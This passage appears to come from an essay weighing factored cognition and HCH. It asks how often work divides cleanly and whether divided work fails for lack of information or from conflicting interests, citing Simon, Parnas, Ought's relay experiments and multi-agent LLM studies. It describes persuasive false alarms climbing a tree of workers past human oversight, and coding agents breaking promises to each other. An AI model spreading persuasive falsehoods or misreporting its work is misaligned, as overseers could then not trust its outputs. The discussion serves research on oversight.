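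One day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in one of them, leaving 719, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). It also revised 14 others, correcting proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. A complete Lean proof rules out a sign error in the argument but not a wrong hypothesis in the statement, and it cannot show that a result is new or important. The independent group of mathematicians OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. In mid-October the papers still awaited independent scrutiny, and Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* describes mathematicians' worries about the time this will take.

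Revisions are normal in new mathematics, and 17 out of 722 in the first days is weak evidence of how many errors remain. For the results with Lean proofs, experts have to check that the formal statement, about a page long, and its definitions match the problem as mathematicians understand it. This is far less work than refereeing a long proof and is probably the most favorable case for replacing understanding with a test, but it still requires someone who knows the problem.

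### Outcomes that come too late or cannot be undone

When nobody can write a good test in advance, a delegator may be able to wait for the outcome and pay based on the result. Tomašev and colleagues propose contracts that hold the payment and the worker's deposit until the work is verified. The task counts as successful unless the delegator objects within a set period, and a panel settles any dispute.

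Suppose the music school had used such a contract, with delivery on 10 January and 60 days to object. Complaints from Berlin arrive within a week, and the contractor changes the web page to convert each pupil's time to Lisbon time. Everything works, and the contract releases the money on 11 March. When the clocks go forward at the end of March, every lesson appears an hour early on the teachers' rota, which still prints UTC. Tomašev and colleagues expect some errors to surface after the deadline, and would record them against the worker's reputation. This gives a worker who wants more business a reason to come back and fix the rota.

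Longer delays are harder to deal with. Wei's diet of bison and broccoli would take years to test on the general population, and a tram line takes about ten years. By then the adviser may have retired, and a model trained on the outcome would have had very little training. For some services, the buyer never learns how good the work was.

Even a prompt outcome may not show who did good work. Wentworth imagines a product that works only if all 100 workers do their part correctly. It fails, and the worker who built one small connector cannot tell, even in hindsight, whether the connector was to blame. If each worker independently has a 1% chance of making a mistake, the product fails about 63% of the time. A failure raises the chance that this particular worker made a mistake from 1% to only about 1.6% (0.01 divided by 0.63). A contract that pays by the final result would therefore treat careful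 and careless workers almost alike. Testing each part separately would help, if that is possible and somebody knows what each part must do.

Karpathy's condition that a model must be able to start again rules out learning from outcomes that nobody can reverse. A program can fail its tests repeatedly before anyone uses it, but a deleted database or a completed financial trade may be impossible to undo. Tomašev and colleagues want stricter limits on authority for tasks with irreversible outcomes, and they want the system to stop at once or call in a person when a critical one goes wrong. They also want AI agents to get explicit confirmation from the user before taking any irreversible step. The user then has to judge the plan before seeing any outcome.

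## How often real work divides cleanly

To test the parts of a job separately, someone first has to find parts that people can do separately. Factored cognition depends on nearly all work having such parts. Wentworth expects to find them in long-practised trades but not in new problems. For a task nobody has done before, factored cognition implies that a careful person can usually divide it, while Wentworth's view implies that the division will often look fine but leave out something that matters.

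Nobody has counted how often real work divides cleanly. There is good theory about what makes work divisible and a good deal of evidence from companies, but most of that evidence is about work that somebody had already chosen to divide.

### Two watchmakers

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, used a parable to explain the value of a good division in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). Hora and Tempus both make watches with 1,000 parts, and whenever the phone rings, the assembly on the bench falls to pieces. Tempus builds each watch in one go, so he loses the whole unfinished watch with each call. Hora designed his watches so that ten parts make a stable unit, ten units make a larger one, and ten of those make a watch. He must complete 111 small assemblies for each watch, but he loses only about five parts' work with each call.

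Let p be the chance that the phone rings while a watchmaker is adding a part. Adding the last of k parts takes 1/(1 − p) tries on average, and before each try he has to put together the other k − 1. The expected number of steps is therefore:

S(k) = (1 + S(k − 1)) / (1 − p), which works out at ((1 − p)⁻ᵏ − 1) / p

Tempus needs S(1,000) steps for a watch, and Hora needs 111 × S(10).

| Chance of a call at each part | Tempus | Hora |
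|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2,316,257 steps | 1,174 steps |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,720 steps | 1,116 steps |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,052 steps | 1,111 steps |

Simon used the first row and calculated that Hora was about 4,000 times as fast as Tempus. The correct figure is 1,973, as *Suggestions for classroom discussion* (Saltzer, 1996) explains. Simon multiplied by the work lost per interruption instead of the work lost per finished assembly. The last row shows that Hora's method also has a drawback. Joining the units adds 110 steps to every watch, so Tempus is faster if calls are rare enough.

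In delegated work, the phone call could stand for any surprise that spoils unfinished work, such as a change of plan. New projects have many surprises, so a good division is most useful there, but Wentworth thinks that is also where it is hardest to find. The parable doesn't help with finding one, because it assumes Hora could design a watch built from subassemblies of ten parts.

Simon's example of a safe comes closer to explaining when work can be divided cleanly. The lock has ten dials with 100 settings each, and a burglar who guesses combinations needs about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the lock is faulty and clicks whenever a dial reaches its correct setting, he needs about 500. The click lets him divide the job because he can confirm that each dial is right before moving to the next. The contractors in Lisbon had no comparable signal, since each part seemed right until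 somebody in Berlin booked a lesson.

Simon called a system nearly decomposable if its parts affect one another only weakly. He imagined an office building with thick walls between the rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. Some hours after a cold night, the cubicles in each room are at about the same temperature, but the rooms take days to even out. Each room behaves almost independently in the short run and responds only to the average temperature of the others in the long run, so one thermometer per room is enough to follow the whole building. Work with this structure is easy to delegate because people need only a summary of the parts they aren't working on, though those working on the same part have to talk constantly.

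Simon thought that most complex systems in nature and society are like this, because only systems built from stable units have time to evolve. But he admitted that people might largely fail to notice complex systems without such a structure, because they couldn't understand them. He also knew of exceptions, such as household consumption, which has strong links to most of the economy. *Complex systems* (2011) adds the example of business lobbies, which may influence both a government's policies and a healthcare company's strategy without being part of either. A later commentary that shares Simon's title, *The architecture of complexity*, describes him as hoping that connections cutting across the hierarchy matter less than the rest.

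Even a weak connection between parts can matter a great deal. The contractors' parts exchanged only one clock time per booking, but that was enough to send teachers to lessons at the wrong hour.

### One program, cut twice

The computer scientist David Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, divided one small program in two ways. The program makes an index that lets a reader look up a line by any of its words. Given the line "Tests catch faults", it also produces "catch faults Tests" and "faults Tests catch", then sorts all the versions of all the lines alphabetically.

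The first division follows the steps of the work. One module reads the lines, one makes the shifted versions, one sorts them, one prints them, and a fifth runs the others in order. All of them read the same tables in the computer's memory. In the second division, a separate module stores the lines, and the other modules call it to get, say, the third character of the second word of line 40. Their code doesn't depend on how the lines are stored. Parnas then listed five decisions that a programmer might later want to change.

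| Decision that changes | Modules to change if cut by step (of 5) | Modules to change if cut by decision (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| The format of the input | 1 | 1 |
| Keeping all the lines in main memory | 5 | 1 |
| Packing four characters into each unit of memory | 5 | 1 |
| Storing an index to the shifted lines instead of the lines themselves | 3 | 1 |
| Sorting the whole list before printing | at least 2 | 1 |

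His rule, now called information hiding, is to find the decisions that are likely to change and give each one to a single module that hides it from the others. The two finished programs could have identical instructions, so a client who ran them could not tell which division the programmers had used until the first change took five people instead of one.

Small experiments suggested to Parnas that most programmers would choose roughly the first division, so even competent people may badly divide a task that can be divided well. His rule also requires someone to foresee what will change, which takes knowledge of the users and the machines. His own second division specified a fixed order for the shifted lines that no other module needed, which he called a design error because it ruled out a version that produces them already sorted. The program was small enough for a good programmer to write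 in a week or two, so nobody should expect a perfect first division of anything larger. But he found the error by thinking about his design afterwards, and it would have been easy to correct.

### A grid of dependencies

Engineers record dependencies in a matrix that lists the tasks down the side and again along the top. A cross means that whoever does the task in that row has to know what was decided in the task in that column. Suppose a city builds two tram lines, and each needs track and overhead power. The poles for the power lines stand beside the track, so moving either the poles or the track means moving the other.

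| | North track | North power | South track | South power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North track | – | × | | |
| North power | × | – | | |
| South track | | | – | × |
| South power | | | × | – |

If the city hires one firm for all the track and another for all the power, every cross marks something the two firms have to settle together. Hiring one firm for each line avoids this, but each firm then has to understand both track and power.

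If the two lines meet at a junction, the North track also depends on the South track, and the best division into two pairs leaves one link between the firms. If every task depends on every other, any division into two pairs leaves four of the six links between them. When a project fails because its parts did not fit, we can't conclude from the failure alone that the work was indivisible, because a much better division may have been available.

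Simon expected most squares in such a grid to be empty, and he was probably right. But a project with 1,000 tasks has 499,500 pairs, and someone has to find the few that are linked. The music school had only three pairs, and its owner missed both of the linked ones.

### What has to cross the boundary

Sometimes people working on separate parts of a task must exchange a lot of information, however well the interface between the parts is designed. Communication complexity, a branch of computer science that Andrew Yao founded in 1979, measures how much information two parties must exchange to answer a question when each holds half of the facts. In its best-known hard problem, Ana and Ben each have a list and want to know whether the lists share any items.

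Suppose Ana and Ben each have a list of the days they are free, and they want to know whether they share one. With only three days, Ana has eight possible lists. Each can be paired with a list for Ben that contains exactly the other days, which gives eight situations with no shared free day. If two of these situations produced the same messages, combining Ana's list from either one with Ben's list from the other would produce those messages too, because each of them sees only their own list and the messages. But in at least one of those two combinations they share a free day, so they would get the wrong answer. The eight situations therefore need eight different conversations, which takes at least three yes-or-no answers, one for each day. For a full year, the same argument gives at least 365.

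Allowing a small chance of error hardly helps, because the amount the two must communicate still grows in proportion to the number of days. Some similar questions require much less communication. Ana and Ben can check whether their lists are identical by comparing short random summaries, and be almost certain after a few dozen yes-or-no answers.

This is a worst case, and if Ana has only two free days she can name them. The result also depends on who holds the information. If both diaries are on paper, 365 workers can each check whether one day is free in both. The problem is trivial to split by date because no worker needs to see any other day, even though it was as hard as possible to split between Ana and Ben.

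HCH can choose the second division whenever the facts are in documents, because its workers can pass each other pointers to them. A company often can't, because much of its knowledge is in particular people's heads, and nobody can give one worker both the designer's and the engineer's experience. The theorem supports Wentworth where specialists can't write down what they know, but supports him much less elsewhere.

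### What happens in organisations

Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s, argued in The Mythical Man-Month (1975) that adding programmers to a late project makes it later, partly because more pairs of people may have to talk to each other. A team of n people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 5 people have 10 pairs and 20 people have 190.

The count of 190 pairs assumes that all 20 people have to talk to each other. If they split into four teams of five and only the leaders talk across teams, there are 40 pairs inside the teams and 6 between the leaders, for a total of 46. This works only if the leaders pass on what matters. Brooks at first wanted every programmer to see the whole design and thought Parnas's advice to hide most of it was a mistake, but twenty years later he wrote that Parnas had been right.

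Brooks's formula also leaves out whether people use the communication paths they have. Wentworth's *Coordination as a Scarce Resource* describes a car dealership whose marketing department advertises particular cars without telling the sales staff which ones, so the staff are surprised when customers call about them. The two groups just don't sit together, and neither is hiding anything. Wentworth has said that his doubts about dividing problems rest largely on cases like this. But advertising cars and selling them divide quite well, and giving the sales staff a daily list of the advertised cars would probably fix most of the trouble. The case is better evidence that people overlook chances to communicate than that the work cannot be split.

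In 1968 the programmer Melvin Conway argued that organisations design systems that copy their own lines of communication. In his example, a company put five people on one compiler (a program that translates code for a machine) and three on another. The first compiler ran in five stages and the second in three.

Alan MacCormack, Carliss Baldwin and John Rusnak tested Conway's law in 2012 by comparing pairs of programs that did the same job, one written by a close-knit company and the other by a loose group of volunteers. In every pair, the volunteers' program had more independent parts. A change to one component could spread up to eight times as far in the company's version. Lyra Colfer and Baldwin (2016) reviewed 142 studies and found the pattern common but not universal in companies and industries, while open projects such as volunteer-written software did not follow it reliably. Conway's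 law is therefore only a tendency, but still an awkward one for a delegator, because people will tend to split a new problem along existing departmental lines, whether or not the problem divides there.

Colfer and Baldwin also concluded that companies in fast-changing industries probably do better if they know about more parts than they make themselves. This supports Wentworth's advice to delegators, since a company that understands the parts it buys is more likely to notice when one no longer fits.

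A division that once worked can also go out of date. Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark (1990) studied the companies that made machines for printing circuits on silicon. The parts changed little from one generation to the next, but the way they worked together changed, and leading companies repeatedly lost their position. When Canon released a machine that held the pattern a tiny distance above the silicon, engineers at Kasper, a leading rival, examined it and judged it a copy of their own. They had missed how much the gap changed what the other parts had to do. They were experts, but their company had organised its work, and to some extent their attention, around the old arrangement.

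### An aircraft and an army

Boeing's 787 is the best-known case of a company outsourcing too much work. Boeing had outside firms design as well as build large sections of the aircraft, and planned mainly to join them. Sections arrived unfinished, and Boeing's staff had to complete them. In 2009 the company postponed the first flight because the aircraft needed reinforcement where the wings made by one Japanese supplier met the central section made by another. That year it also bought the South Carolina factory of one of its main suppliers. The first customer received its aircraft in September 2011, more than three years late.

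Poor division was not the only cause of the 787's delays. The aircraft used far more carbon fibre than any earlier airliner, fasteners ran short, and a strike stopped work for about two months in 2008. Boeing had also divided the earlier 777 among many teams, and delivered it on schedule in 1995. *How to partition teams to move fast?*, an online dialogue about organising projects, reports that the 777 had as many as 240 design teams of 40 people each. That makes 28,680 pairs of teams, too many for one manager to follow, so each team had an integration manager who tracked how its changes would affect other teams and called them together if the designs clashed. Two aircraft are weak evidence, but the comparison suggests that the design of an airliner can be divided if enough people work on coordinating the teams. Boeing had to keep paying those people, so this isn't the clean division that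 proponents of factored cognition hope for.

Wentworth's favourite remedy for scarce translators is the Goldwater-Nichols Act, which made joint service a requirement for promotion to general or admiral. *Interfaces as a Scarce Resource* calls this service a "joint mission", but the Act required a joint duty assignment, a posting that usually lasts years. It also allowed waivers, for example for some technical specialists.

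The timing weakens his claim that the first Iraq war proved the rule's value. The fighting began in January 1991, just over four years after the Act, when the promotion rule had barely begun to change who held senior posts. Norman Schwarzkopf, who led the coalition forces, had been a general since the 1970s. Another part of the Act, which took effect much sooner, gave each regional commander clear authority over forces from every service in the region. Congress had divided military operations by place instead of by service, as the city could divide its work by tram line instead of by trade. The case may be stronger evidence for choosing a better division than for training translators.

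### Whether people design interfaces or discover them

Much of the economy depends on work that divides cleanly. Workers on a car assembly line each do a few operations, a builder can buy bolts and nuts from companies that have never heard of each other, and thousands of programmers contribute to the Linux operating system without meeting.

Wentworth's best explanation is that these divisions took a long time to find. Joseph Whitworth collected screws from workshops around the country and in 1841 proposed a compromise between them as the first British standard for screw threads, rather than working one out from first principles. Ford had been building the Model T for five years when it introduced the moving assembly line in 1913. Saltzer points out that computers on early networks had names from a single flat list, and that the present system came later. In this exceptionally clean division,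 one organisation hands out "edu", its holder hands out "mit", and someone at MIT can name a computer without asking anybody else.

Engineers do sometimes design interfaces in advance. IBM did so for System/360, a family of computers announced in 1964 with standard connections between processors and other equipment, and rival firms were soon selling disk drives that plugged into it. But IBM's engineers had already spent a decade building computers that did not work together. The operating system for the same machines, which Brooks managed, was a much newer kind of product, and it came out late and well over budget. People seem able to design good interfaces in advance for things they have already built several times.

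Figures from large industrial projects also suggest that repeating a known division of work takes almost no extra coordination, while novel work takes a lot. *How to partition teams to move fast?* quotes a book by a consultant with records of 13,000 projects. According to the book, adding a unit that liquefies natural gas to an existing site takes a core team of 20 to 35 people, and building two takes no more. A chemical plant that costs the same but uses new technology may need 50% more people, partly because it splits into subprojects that need coordinating.

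The two people in the dialogue disagree about how a manager should divide the work on a new project. One thinks the manager should look hard for places where little has to pass between teams and split the work there. The other expects the first split to fail and thinks the real harm comes from treating it as correct. In the second speaker's example, a worker who has been told to ignore the other team plans to install a testing machine that will shake the whole office building. The plan breaks no rule about how the teams' products fit together. By the end, they mostly agree that people should communicate best where their tasks depend on each other most, but the second speaker adds that on a new kind of project, nobody knows yet which tasks those are.

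An experiment from the 1980s gives this speaker some support. *Wicked Problems and Social Complexity* (Conklin, 2001) describes how expert computer chip designers had to design the controls for a set of lifts, which none of them had done before. The textbook method was to understand the problem first, then divide it and fill in the details. The designers instead went straight to details, such as which processors to use, and then returned to the problem. One considered sending idle lifts to the ground floor, then decided only one was needed there, then realised that someone has to vacuum them all. The designers' understanding of the problem was still changing when the session ended. But they worked alone, and the experiment as Conklin reports it does not show that a fixed division would have produced a worse design.

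Defenders of factored cognition can accept all this and reply that very fast copies of a worker could gain long experience quickly. They could try 100 ways to divide a problem in an afternoon and keep the best. That would help with a program like Parnas's index, where thinking alone can expose a bad division. It would help less with lifts, since some worker in the tree would have to remember the vacuum cleaner, and less still where people learn about a link between parts only when something breaks.

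### An experiment that could settle it

The evidence so far is biased in both directions. It can overstate how often work divides cleanly, because large companies mostly do work that somebody managed to divide, and work that nobody could divide often goes to one person and never counts as a failure. It can also understate it, because the news covers airliners that are late but not those whose work was divided well.

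A fairer test would use new tasks from several fields, chosen before anyone knew how well they would divide. One person would split each task and write down the interfaces between the parts, and separate workers would each do a part without seeing the rest. A second group would do the whole task in the same total hours, with everything in view. People who know the field would compare the results, and the researchers would record every link the division had missed. Then someone would divide the task again, first without that record and then with it.

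If the first division of a task usually works, factored cognition has the premise it needs. If the first division fails and later ones succeed only with the record of missed links, tasks can be divided, but someone has to notice what went wrong, so Wentworth's argument about judges matters most. If even people with the record keep losing something essential, he is right about tasks of that kind.

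The sample would have to be large. If one division in 100 fails, a trial of 20 tasks will find no failures 82% of the time. Yet a plan with 200 such divisions would fail about seven times in eight, unless somebody caught the bad division in time.

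## Whether divided work fails for lack of information or from conflicting interests

People may fail to catch a bad division of work because they don't know enough, or because they have something to gain by keeping quiet. HCH would remove the motive to keep quiet if its workers are copies of one person and all want the same thing, so its defenders have to hope that conflicting interests cause most of the trouble in ordinary organisations. Wei Dai thinks they probably do, but Wentworth disagrees.

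### What economists blame

Wentworth and Wei Dai argued about this in 2022, after Wentworth again compared HCH to a bureaucracy. Wei Dai appealed to the theory of the firm, the economic study of why people form companies. In his reading, every explanation depends on people wanting different things. Without that assumption, most of the waste that economists call transaction costs disappears, and it is hard to explain why anyone joins a large company instead of selling their services day by day.

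A standard result shows how much value conflicting interests can waste. Suppose a seller and a buyer each privately value a used piano at somewhere between €0 and €1,000, with every figure equally likely. If they were two copies of one person with a shared purse, they would tell each other their figures, the piano would change hands whenever the buyer valued it more, and no value would be lost. But each wants a better price, which gives each a reason to misstate the figure. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, if both must be willing to take part and nobody subsidises the sale, then even under the best possible rules it goes through only when the buyer values the piano at least €250 more than the seller does. About 44% of the worthwhile sales then fail. Most of these would have gained little, so the loss is about 16% of the total possible gain.

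Wei Dai also pointed out that people are expensive, so companies have to economise on them. He asked whether coordination would still be scarce if anyone could add coordinators for almost nothing. Wentworth replied that if more coordinators helped much, companies would already spend a large part of their budgets on them. He then countered his own argument by saying that managers do the hiring and may not want to hire people who would compete with them for influence. This counterargument favours Wei Dai's view because it involves a conflict of interest.

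### A price in an honest house

Wentworth had studied the same theory and concluded that a major difficulty was credit assignment, or working out whose work made the result better or worse. Wei Dai objected that everyone in a company has a reason to claim too much credit. Wentworth answered that people hardly did this at most of the start-ups he had worked for, which had about 20 staff each, but they still had plenty of coordination problems. He also thought economists had neglected how useful prices are to people who agree with one another, who can use them to see what a choice costs everybody else.

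Another commenter gave the example of his group house, which spent hours each week early in the pandemic negotiating rules, such as whether takeaway food had to go in the oven for 20 minutes. The housemates later replaced most of this with a charge of one dollar per microcovid, a one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus. They set the price by estimating what an infection would cost each of them, which added up to about a million dollars. A housemate invited to a dinner with a risk of 80 microcovids then only had to decide whether it was worth $80. Under the old system, the others would have had to find out how much the dinner mattered to him, and he would have had to find out how much the risk mattered to each of them.

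According to the commenter, everyone trusted everyone else to report risks honestly, and the charge still saved a great deal of negotiation. But their interests differed, because the guest enjoyed the dinner while the others only shared the risk, so the charge also gave him a reason to consider them. In the commenter's second example, which is closer to a shared goal, members of his team sometimes named a price for working late or moving desks. The price was often higher than the person asking expected, because the request would cause some inconvenience that person had not known about.

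Wei Dai agreed that prices can save honest people work, but he thought HCH needed that saving less because, with unlimited free labour, it could find out everyone's costs the slow way. He asked why shared aims and free labour would still not be enough, although he was sceptical of HCH for other reasons.

Wentworth's earlier essay, *Real-World Coordination Problems are Usually Information Problems*, makes a broader case. Biologists have problems that econometricians (statisticians who work on economic data) already know how to solve, but the two groups rarely talk and use different words for the same things. When the United States invaded Grenada in 1983, the army and the marines had incompatible radios, and by Wentworth's account an army officer had to call a base in North Carolina from a pay phone to reach the marines.

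One reader replied that conflicting aims and a lack of trust often cause the information problems. The radios fit that explanation, since the services bought their equipment separately and had long guarded their own budgets. The biologists fit Wentworth's explanation better. He thought most such problems would disappear if the right two or three people spent a day talking in a room, and that the hard part was finding them. HCH can use many people, but each of them works for less than a day.

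### One goal and two sets of facts

Wei Dai asked for a theory or model that would show why HCH should have trouble with credit assignment. Economists have a theory of a closely related problem, which Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner set out in *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972). The members of a team, in their sense, share a single measure of success, but each sees only some of the facts and has to act on those. Marschak and Radner study which rule each member should follow and how much the members would gain by talking.

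Suppose two copies of one salesperson work in different towns for the same furniture workshop. Each copy gets one offer a week, which is equally likely to be good (€90,000) or poor (€60,000). The workshop spends €30,000 to fill one order but €100,000 to fill two, because the second requires overtime. It should accept both offers if both are good, and otherwise only one.

| What the two copies do | Average weekly profit |
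|---|---|
| Both accept every offer | €50,000 |
| Both accept only good offers | €50,000 |
| One accepts every offer, the other accepts only good ones | €55,000 |
| Both know both offers before they decide | €57,500 |

The copies lose money in the first three rows, although neither would ever mislead the other. Without a phone call, the best plan gives the two identical copies different rules, so somebody has to decide beforehand which copy follows which rule.

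A single yes-or-no message recovers the whole loss. The first copy accepts only good offers and tells the second whether its offer was good. The second accepts every good offer, and accepts a poor one only if the first copy's was also poor. The example supports both Wentworth's claim that honest people with one goal can fail for lack of information and Wei Dai's hope that easy communication can solve the problem. But both copies already know that overtime is expensive and which two offers are possible. The contractors in Lisbon also shared a phone network, but they never thought to ask about clocks.

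Working out the rules can be much harder than sending the messages, even when workers share a goal. In 2000 Daniel Bernstein, Shlomo Zilberstein and Neil Immerman studied teams with a shared goal that act many times in a changing world. If one worker sees everything, a computer can find the best plan in polynomial time. If two workers see different things, no program can find it that fast in every case, even if the workers know exactly how their world behaves. This is a worst case, and a team can usually manage with a plan that isn't the best.

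### How a mistake can climb a tree

Wentworth's other argument is about persuasive mistakes. He imagines a worker deep in the tree who ignores the question and instead writes that the person at the top urgently needs to know something, and gives an argument for it. If the argument is compelling, the next worker passes it up. A large tree will produce many such messages, and the most persuasive will tend to reach the top whether or not they are true.

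An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. In the tree of 10,101 people, everyone above the bottom level reads 100 answers. Suppose that one bottom worker in 1,000 sends such a message, and that anyone who receives at least one passes one on half the time. About five of the 100 answers that reach the top will then carry a false alarm. With one more level, about 50 will. In a tree this wide, false alarms become more common at each level unless the people who receive one are careful enough to pass it on less than about 1% of the time.

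Wentworth also expects copies of a well-meaning person to keep that person's bad habits. They may reflexively leave out evidence against their own answers, or blame someone else's part of the work when a prediction fails. Leaving out that evidence makes an answer more convincing, so it may spread further.

Shah accepted that this could become a major problem but knew of no good real-world evidence that it alone makes teams not worth having. Wentworth thought copies of himself would watch for such messages, but he distrusted his own optimism. He said most people probably believe a bureaucracy made up of copies of themselves would avoid the usual mistakes, and that most of them are probably wrong.

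### Ten minutes each

Ought's relay experiment comes closer to testing this than arguments about companies do, because its players had little to gain from misleading anyone. Buck Shlegeris had proposed the game on his blog in 2017. One player gets a programming problem, works on it for ten minutes and leaves notes for the next, who has never seen it. Shlegeris guessed that building the visible part of a website this way would take less than twice as long as usual. He doubted that any number of copies of him could translate a complicated sentence into idiomatic French in ten-minute turns. He also expected the length of the turns to matter a great deal. Ten-second turns seemed impossible to him, and two-week turns much easier.

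Ought ran the game in late 2018 with mathematical puzzles that players had to solve by writing a program. According to Ought, 98 people signed up, took 281 turns on 40 problems, and solved four of them.

The relays' 281 turns on 40 problems averaged only 70 minutes per problem. A player working alone would have needed between 20 and 90 minutes, so many of the relays would have run out of time even if dividing the work had not slowed them down. Some players could not have solved these problems alone either, which made it hard for Ought to tell how many failures came from the division.

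The way the relays failed is more informative than their score. In the longest relay, 41 players spent almost seven hours on one problem. One line of their program wrongly marked the first digit of a number as missing, and the mistake was still there when the last player finished. Each player had ten minutes, which was too short to understand a large program and find the fault in it. Ought also noted that players found it hard to trust that strangers had not left bugs in the code, a doubt about the strangers' competence rather than their honesty.

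One participant described opening a ten-page document that listed everything earlier players had tried but gave no clear next step. In a few cases, reading the problem and the notes took all ten minutes. The participant made the most progress when somebody had left a self-contained task. On one problem, the group needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, and a player could write that test without understanding the rest of the problem.

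Another participant gave Wentworth a harsher account, in which the notes were mostly useless, people repeated one another's work, and eventually one person, usually the same one, ignored the notes and solved the whole problem in a single turn. Shah had predicted something similar in writing before anyone played, though he would have been significantly more optimistic about 30-minute turns. But the notes sometimes helped. Players on one problem steadily improved their predecessors' mathematics, and a group on another came within 0.00000001 of the right answer.

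Ought also tested a tree of questions, which is closer to HCH. Seven to ten people at a time met online for seven one-hour sessions, mostly to answer reading-comprehension questions from an American college entrance exam. In most sessions, each person had about 90 seconds for each piece. A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took the group at least one to two hours. The time limit made people frantic, so Ought became more hopeful about limiting how much each worker could read and write, for instance to 400 characters. Ought thought the participants could learn to answer such questions reliably with practice and more time. It concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

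These experiments support Wentworth's claim that people with one goal can waste most of their effort because they lack context. They cannot show that this matters more than conflicting interests, because they included no group whose members wanted different things. They are also consistent with Shah's reply that practice would take much less effort for AI. Every new human player has to learn how to leave good notes, but developers could work out a method once and give it to every copy of a model. Wentworth accepted this point and said that if HCH depends on it, its proponents should make it central to their proposals and test it on people.

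Byrnes has seen similar trouble in engineering teams that had far more than ten minutes. He says ten people can design a better device than any one of them could, but only if they constantly explain things to each other until they all understand much of the whole. Sometimes the best way to fix a problem with a laser is to change the algorithm, and someone who knows only lasers won't think of that. He thinks the project would collapse if the ten people were replaced with 100 who each spent a tenth of the time on it.

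### Hired strangers

Researchers who hire workers over the internet usually divide a job into small tasks that anyone can do separately, such as labelling a photograph. Retelny (2017) argues in *Expert crowdsourcing with flash teams and organizations* that design and web development cannot be divided this way.

An earlier paper by Retelny, Robaszkiewicz and colleagues, *Expert Crowdsourcing with Flash Teams*, proposed hiring experts for larger tasks, linking the tasks in a set order, and using software to manage the handovers. In their trials, teams organized this way built design prototypes, a course and an animation in about half the working time of teams that managed themselves. This is good evidence that strangers can divide skilled work if somebody plans how the parts connect.

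In 2017 Retelny, Michael Bernstein and Melissa Valentine followed 22 workers in six such teams as they built web applications. The fixed sequence of tasks helped the workers keep track of who was doing what, but it often stopped them from changing the plan when they learned something during the work. The researchers concluded that any system that fixes the whole sequence beforehand may remain unable to handle complex work. Their alternative, flash organisations, gave workers roles in a temporary hierarchy and let them change its structure as they worked.

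The workers on the six teams had learned something the plan's author had not known, and the plan gave them no good way to use it. Their difficulty does not look like a conflict over money, even though hired workers want their fee, which is different from wanting the best possible website.

### Agents that serve one user

Many companies now divide tasks among AI agents, programs in which a language model takes a series of actions towards a goal. The agents usually all serve one user, are often copies of one model, and have no careers or departments to protect. If conflicting interests caused most failures in divided work, teams of agents should do fairly well.

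Cemri and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied seven popular systems of this kind. They drew up a list of 14 kinds of failure by closely analysing 150 records of agents at work, then released more than 1,600 labelled records. Human annotators largely agreed on how to classify the failures. The 14 kinds form three groups:

- faults in the design of the system, such as an unclear role or no rule for when to stop;
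- agents out of step with each other, through conflicting assumptions or information that one has and another needs;
- poor checking of the result, or stopping too early.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents' failures, reports that in an early version of the study, the first group made up about 42% of failures, the second about 37%, and the third the remaining 21% or so. Teams also often did little better than single agents. So divided work can fail without rivalry, although a bad instruction from the designer is a different problem from agents not sharing what they know.

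Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran the most careful comparison between teams and single agents. They tried a single agent and four team designs on six kinds of task, with nine models from three companies, for 260 combinations in total. All had the same tools and total amount of computing. In one team design, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers. In the others, they reported to a coordinating agent, talked directly to one another, or did both.

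| Kind of task | Worst team compared with one agent | Best team compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Finding information on the web | −35% | +9% |
| Common office tasks | −11% | +6% |
| Running a computer by typed commands | −19% | +2% |
| Repairing open-source software | −15% | −2% |
| Making objects in the game Minecraft | −70% | −39% |

In financial analysis, a single agent had to go through news and company filings one after another, and it ran out of steps before it had looked widely enough. A team could search several sources at once. To make a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the blocks and finished in three steps. A team assigned one agent to find the recipe, a second to list the available blocks and a third to build. But finding the recipe took one step and every agent could already see the blocks, so only the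 third agent had a useful job.

Neither Wentworth's explanation nor Wei Dai's fits the Minecraft result very well. The agents wanted the same thing and could all see the facts. They lost because they spent a limited budget discussing a job that did not need dividing.

Kim and colleagues held total computing fixed, so each member of a team got only part of what a single agent had. That comparison suits a company that pays for computing, but not HCH, which has no limit on computing. Still, extra computing would not have helped the team in Minecraft see anything new. Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to do worse than one agent once that agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. If that pattern holds, better models will leave fewer tasks on which a team is worth using.

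### Two coding agents and one bird

*CooperBench* (2026), a set of more than 600 programming tasks, tests agents on a problem much like the music school's. Two agents each add a different feature to the same program, and the features can clash unless the agents coordinate. On average, their success rate was about 30% lower than when one agent did both jobs. The agents could send each other messages, but many were vague, wrong or badly timed. Agents also broke promises about which part of the code they would change, and made false assumptions about what their partner was doing. They had nothing to gain by breaking these promises, whereas a broken promise between people might suggest self-interest.

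In June 2025, two companies gave seemingly opposite advice on teams of AI agents. Cognition, which makes a programming agent called Devin, told developers not to build them. It gave the example of a simple game in which a bird flies between pipes. One agent makes a background that belongs in a Super Mario game, another makes a bird that does not match it, and a third has to combine them. The first two agents each made choices that no one had written down. Cognition advised giving every agent the full record of what the others have done, not just a message, or better still, using one agent for the whole job.

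In the same month, Anthropic described a research system in which a lead agent sends several others to search the web at once. On Anthropic's own tests, it did about 90% better than a single agent. One test question asked for the board members of every information technology company in a large stock index, a task the lead agent can divide by company. In early versions, vague instructions from the lead agent caused problems. When it asked for research on the shortage of computer chips, one agent looked into the car industry's 2021 crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supplies.

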